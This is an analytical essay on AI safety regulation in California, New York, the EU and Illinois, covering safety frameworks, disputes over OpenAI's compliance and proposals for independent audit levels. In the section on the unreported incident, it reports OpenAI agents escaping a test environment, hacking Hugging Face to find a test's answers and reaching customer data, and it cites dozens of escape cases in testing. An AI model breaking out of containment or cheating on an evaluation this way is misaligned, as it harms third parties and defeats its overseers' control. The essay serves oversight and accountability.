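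Most of these companies show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Signatories that make the most advanced models send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the act. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (ITPro).

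The EU's rules depend mainly on the regulator, because customers cannot choose a safer developer using a report that only the AI Office has read. California's rules also rely on journalists, campaigners and rivals reading what companies publish.

| Law | A document exists | The developer follows it | An outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public framework, public report on each model | Must comply with its own framework | No routine check, but the attorney general can sue |
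| RAISE Act | Public framework, disclosures filed with the state | Must adhere to its own framework | No routine audit, but a regulator can make and enforce rules |
| EU AI Act | Public training summary, other documents for officials | Must reduce systemic risks, whatever its own plan promises | AI Office can demand documents and test models |

None of the three laws requires regular independent audits, but an Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 requires large AI companies to write risk frameworks and undergo annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

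### Frameworks that came before the laws

Most leading developers had published a safety framework before any law required one. The opening findings of SB 53 describe these frameworks as an established industry practice and criticize only the reporting as inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. Counting published frameworks before and after January 2026 would therefore credit the law with documents that already existed.

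OpenAI's second framework is a clearer case of a company publishing a document because of a law. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when it published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the new document shows how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

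The European law may have shaped this document more than the Californian one. The document's four risk categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. All four are on the Commission's list of systemic risks, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. OpenAI also published the document more than four months after SB 53 took effect but less than three months before the Commission could start issuing fines.

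It is harder to tell whether the laws made frameworks better. Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks weak in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and no published study seems to have repeated the assessment since. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and requires companies only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still treats the right level of detail in a framework as an open question.

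Developers can also rewrite their frameworks to promise less. SB 53 requires them to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, but it doesn't stop them from weakening a commitment. The leading companies that in 2026 weakened their pledges to pause development could do so lawfully if they explained the changes on time.

### Promises that can be broken

SB 53's main innovation is that a company can now be fined for breaking its own safety framework. The first public test came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that the company had not put them in place.

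OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy. If companies can resolve an ambiguity in their own favour on the day of a release, a duty to follow the framework constrains them only weakly.

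The second dispute is easier for outsiders to judge. OpenAI committed in its Frontier Governance Framework to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but Nolan and Forlini found no tiers for any of them. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The Midas Project accused the company of at least three violations that year.

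OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It could argue that it carries out the new framework through the old assessments. But SB 53 requires the report on each model to summarise the assessments made under the company's framework and their results. Readers of these reports could not find a result for loss of control. No court has ruled on the question, and the attorney general's office would not tell Nolan in February whether it was investigating. The office does not seem to have sought a penalty under SB 53 from any company since.

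OpenAI would have avoided the second accusation if it had never promised to assign tiers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the rules are "totally up to" the companies, which only have to follow them. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to remove specific promises from the next version of its framework. Open-source maintainers would have the same incentive if a registry punished them for breaking a security policy but accepted an empty one. SB 53 needs a minimum standard for frameworks, or raters who mark down vague ones, to counteract this incentive.

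The EU is less exposed to this problem because it requires companies to reduce systemic risk regardless of what they have promised. But regulators then have to decide how much reduction is enough, and they may know less about a model than its developer does.

### The incident that did not have to be reported

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. About 700 agents attacked it over roughly two and a half days, according to a later lawsuit. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and said they had reached five customer datasets.

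This looks like the kind of event for which SB 53 created incident reports, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only in a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An incident without injury or damage counts only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in arguably came close to that, and a broader threshold would have removed the doubt about whether it had to be reported.

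OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July anyway. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53 provides only for fines, while Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company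 for a problem every major lab has identified.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI contains the best available evidence of what outside checks add to disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 public. These are allegations, and the two totals may not count the same kinds of event. If the totals are roughly right and comparable, OpenAI had published about a third of the cases it disclosed to investigators.

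Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. So far, the public challenges to OpenAI have come from a watchdog that read its documents and from an investigation that followed a widely reported attack.

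Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, or whether any reports were late, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027. If the first total is zero, that may only be because the threshold for reporting is high.

The EU's AI Office can do more than California to check a company's claims. It can demand documents and access to a model, commission independent evaluations, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over advanced AI.

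The Office prefers to begin with private discussions with providers, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It has held them since 2025 and will move to enforcement only if they are not sufficient. The attack on Hugging Face came to light 12 days before the Commission's powers took effect. A European association of small technology companies complained to Tech Policy Press that "Europe's response to it has been silence". The dialogues may well have changed what companies do, but the public cannot tell because they are private.

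### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot create justified trust, because many of the important details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. The paper, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) with contributors from more than 25 organisations, proposes that outside experts examine AI companies in roughly the way accountants examine their finances. A company can show an auditor information it would never publish.

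They want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions. A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it, as the Hugging Face attack later showed.

Audits can differ greatly in depth, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust.

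| Level | What the auditors work from | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides, about a particular system | The system has the stated properties, if the company told the truth |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, covering risks across the company | The company's claims hold up, with less reliance on its word |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions left | The claims hold up unless the company deceived the auditors skilfully |
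| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect deception that matters | The claims hold up, and the company did not hide anything important |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, and they call for research and pilot projects to make such audits possible.

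The dispute over OpenAI's incidents shows how the difference could matter. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-6 Astra might have confirmed the company's test results without examining the other incidents. An AAL-2 auditor with access to internal records and staff would probably have learned of many of them. If a company tried to hide such incidents, only an AAL-4 audit could reliably find them.

The levels rate the audit, not the company. A company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit, and customers would still learn more from its report than from a glowing one at AAL-1. "AAL-2 audited" would look good in an advertisement whatever the findings, so auditors would need to publish the level and their findings together. People can misread SLSA's build levels in a similar way.

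### Objections to outside audits

The first objection is that a deep audit takes time from a company's senior engineers as well as from auditors, and few people have the right skills. A developer able to train a leading model has the resources for this, and the revenue threshold in the state laws exempts small firms. The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues want the number of audit firms to grow quickly without a loss of quality, but those aims conflict, and a law that requires audits before enough experts exist will produce bad audits. The group suggests an accreditation scheme and more automated checks.

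Companies also worry that an auditor could leak a model's inner workings to a competitor, or that a hacker could steal the auditor's files. The paper proposes letting a few auditors inspect the most sensitive material on company premises under strict confidentiality agreements, or having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The public would get a shortened report, while the board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full one. Companies already accept similar arrangements with financial auditors and with specialists they hire to break into their networks. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but an auditor has less reason than the developer to hide bad news.

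An auditor who is paid by the company and wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient one, and wait for a period before moving to or from a company they might audit. The last rule matters because the pool of experts is small. Dean Ball, one of the paper's contributors, has since joined OpenAI, according to Singer and colleagues.

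The paper also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but does not choose one. Public money alone would not solve the problem, since restaurant grades in San Diego became inflated even though the inspectors did not work for the restaurants. Supervisors would have to re-examine some audits and publish how often their results differed from the auditors' results.

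Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business if audits became compulsory, which is a reason to be careful with its estimate of how much audits would help. The paper's argument that companies should not evaluate themselves does not depend on that estimate.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies would learn what auditors ask for, produce it on time, and otherwise carry on as before. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and warn against audits becoming a "checkbox exercise". They would let auditors choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's, protect the criteria from gaming, and follow up unexpected problems. They also want each finding to expire when the conditions behind it change, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

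With yearly audits, as in Illinois, new models can go unaudited for months. OpenAI released at least three major models between June and September 2026, so an audit in May would have covered none of them. Brundage and colleagues propose adding a review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring in between. This would cost more and require continuous access.

There is no direct evidence yet that audits make AI companies safer. Comparing companies that volunteer for an audit with companies that refuse would introduce a selection effect, which compulsory audits avoid by removing the choice. Illinois could learn more from its first audits if auditors recorded each problem they found and the next year's auditors checked whether the company had fixed it.
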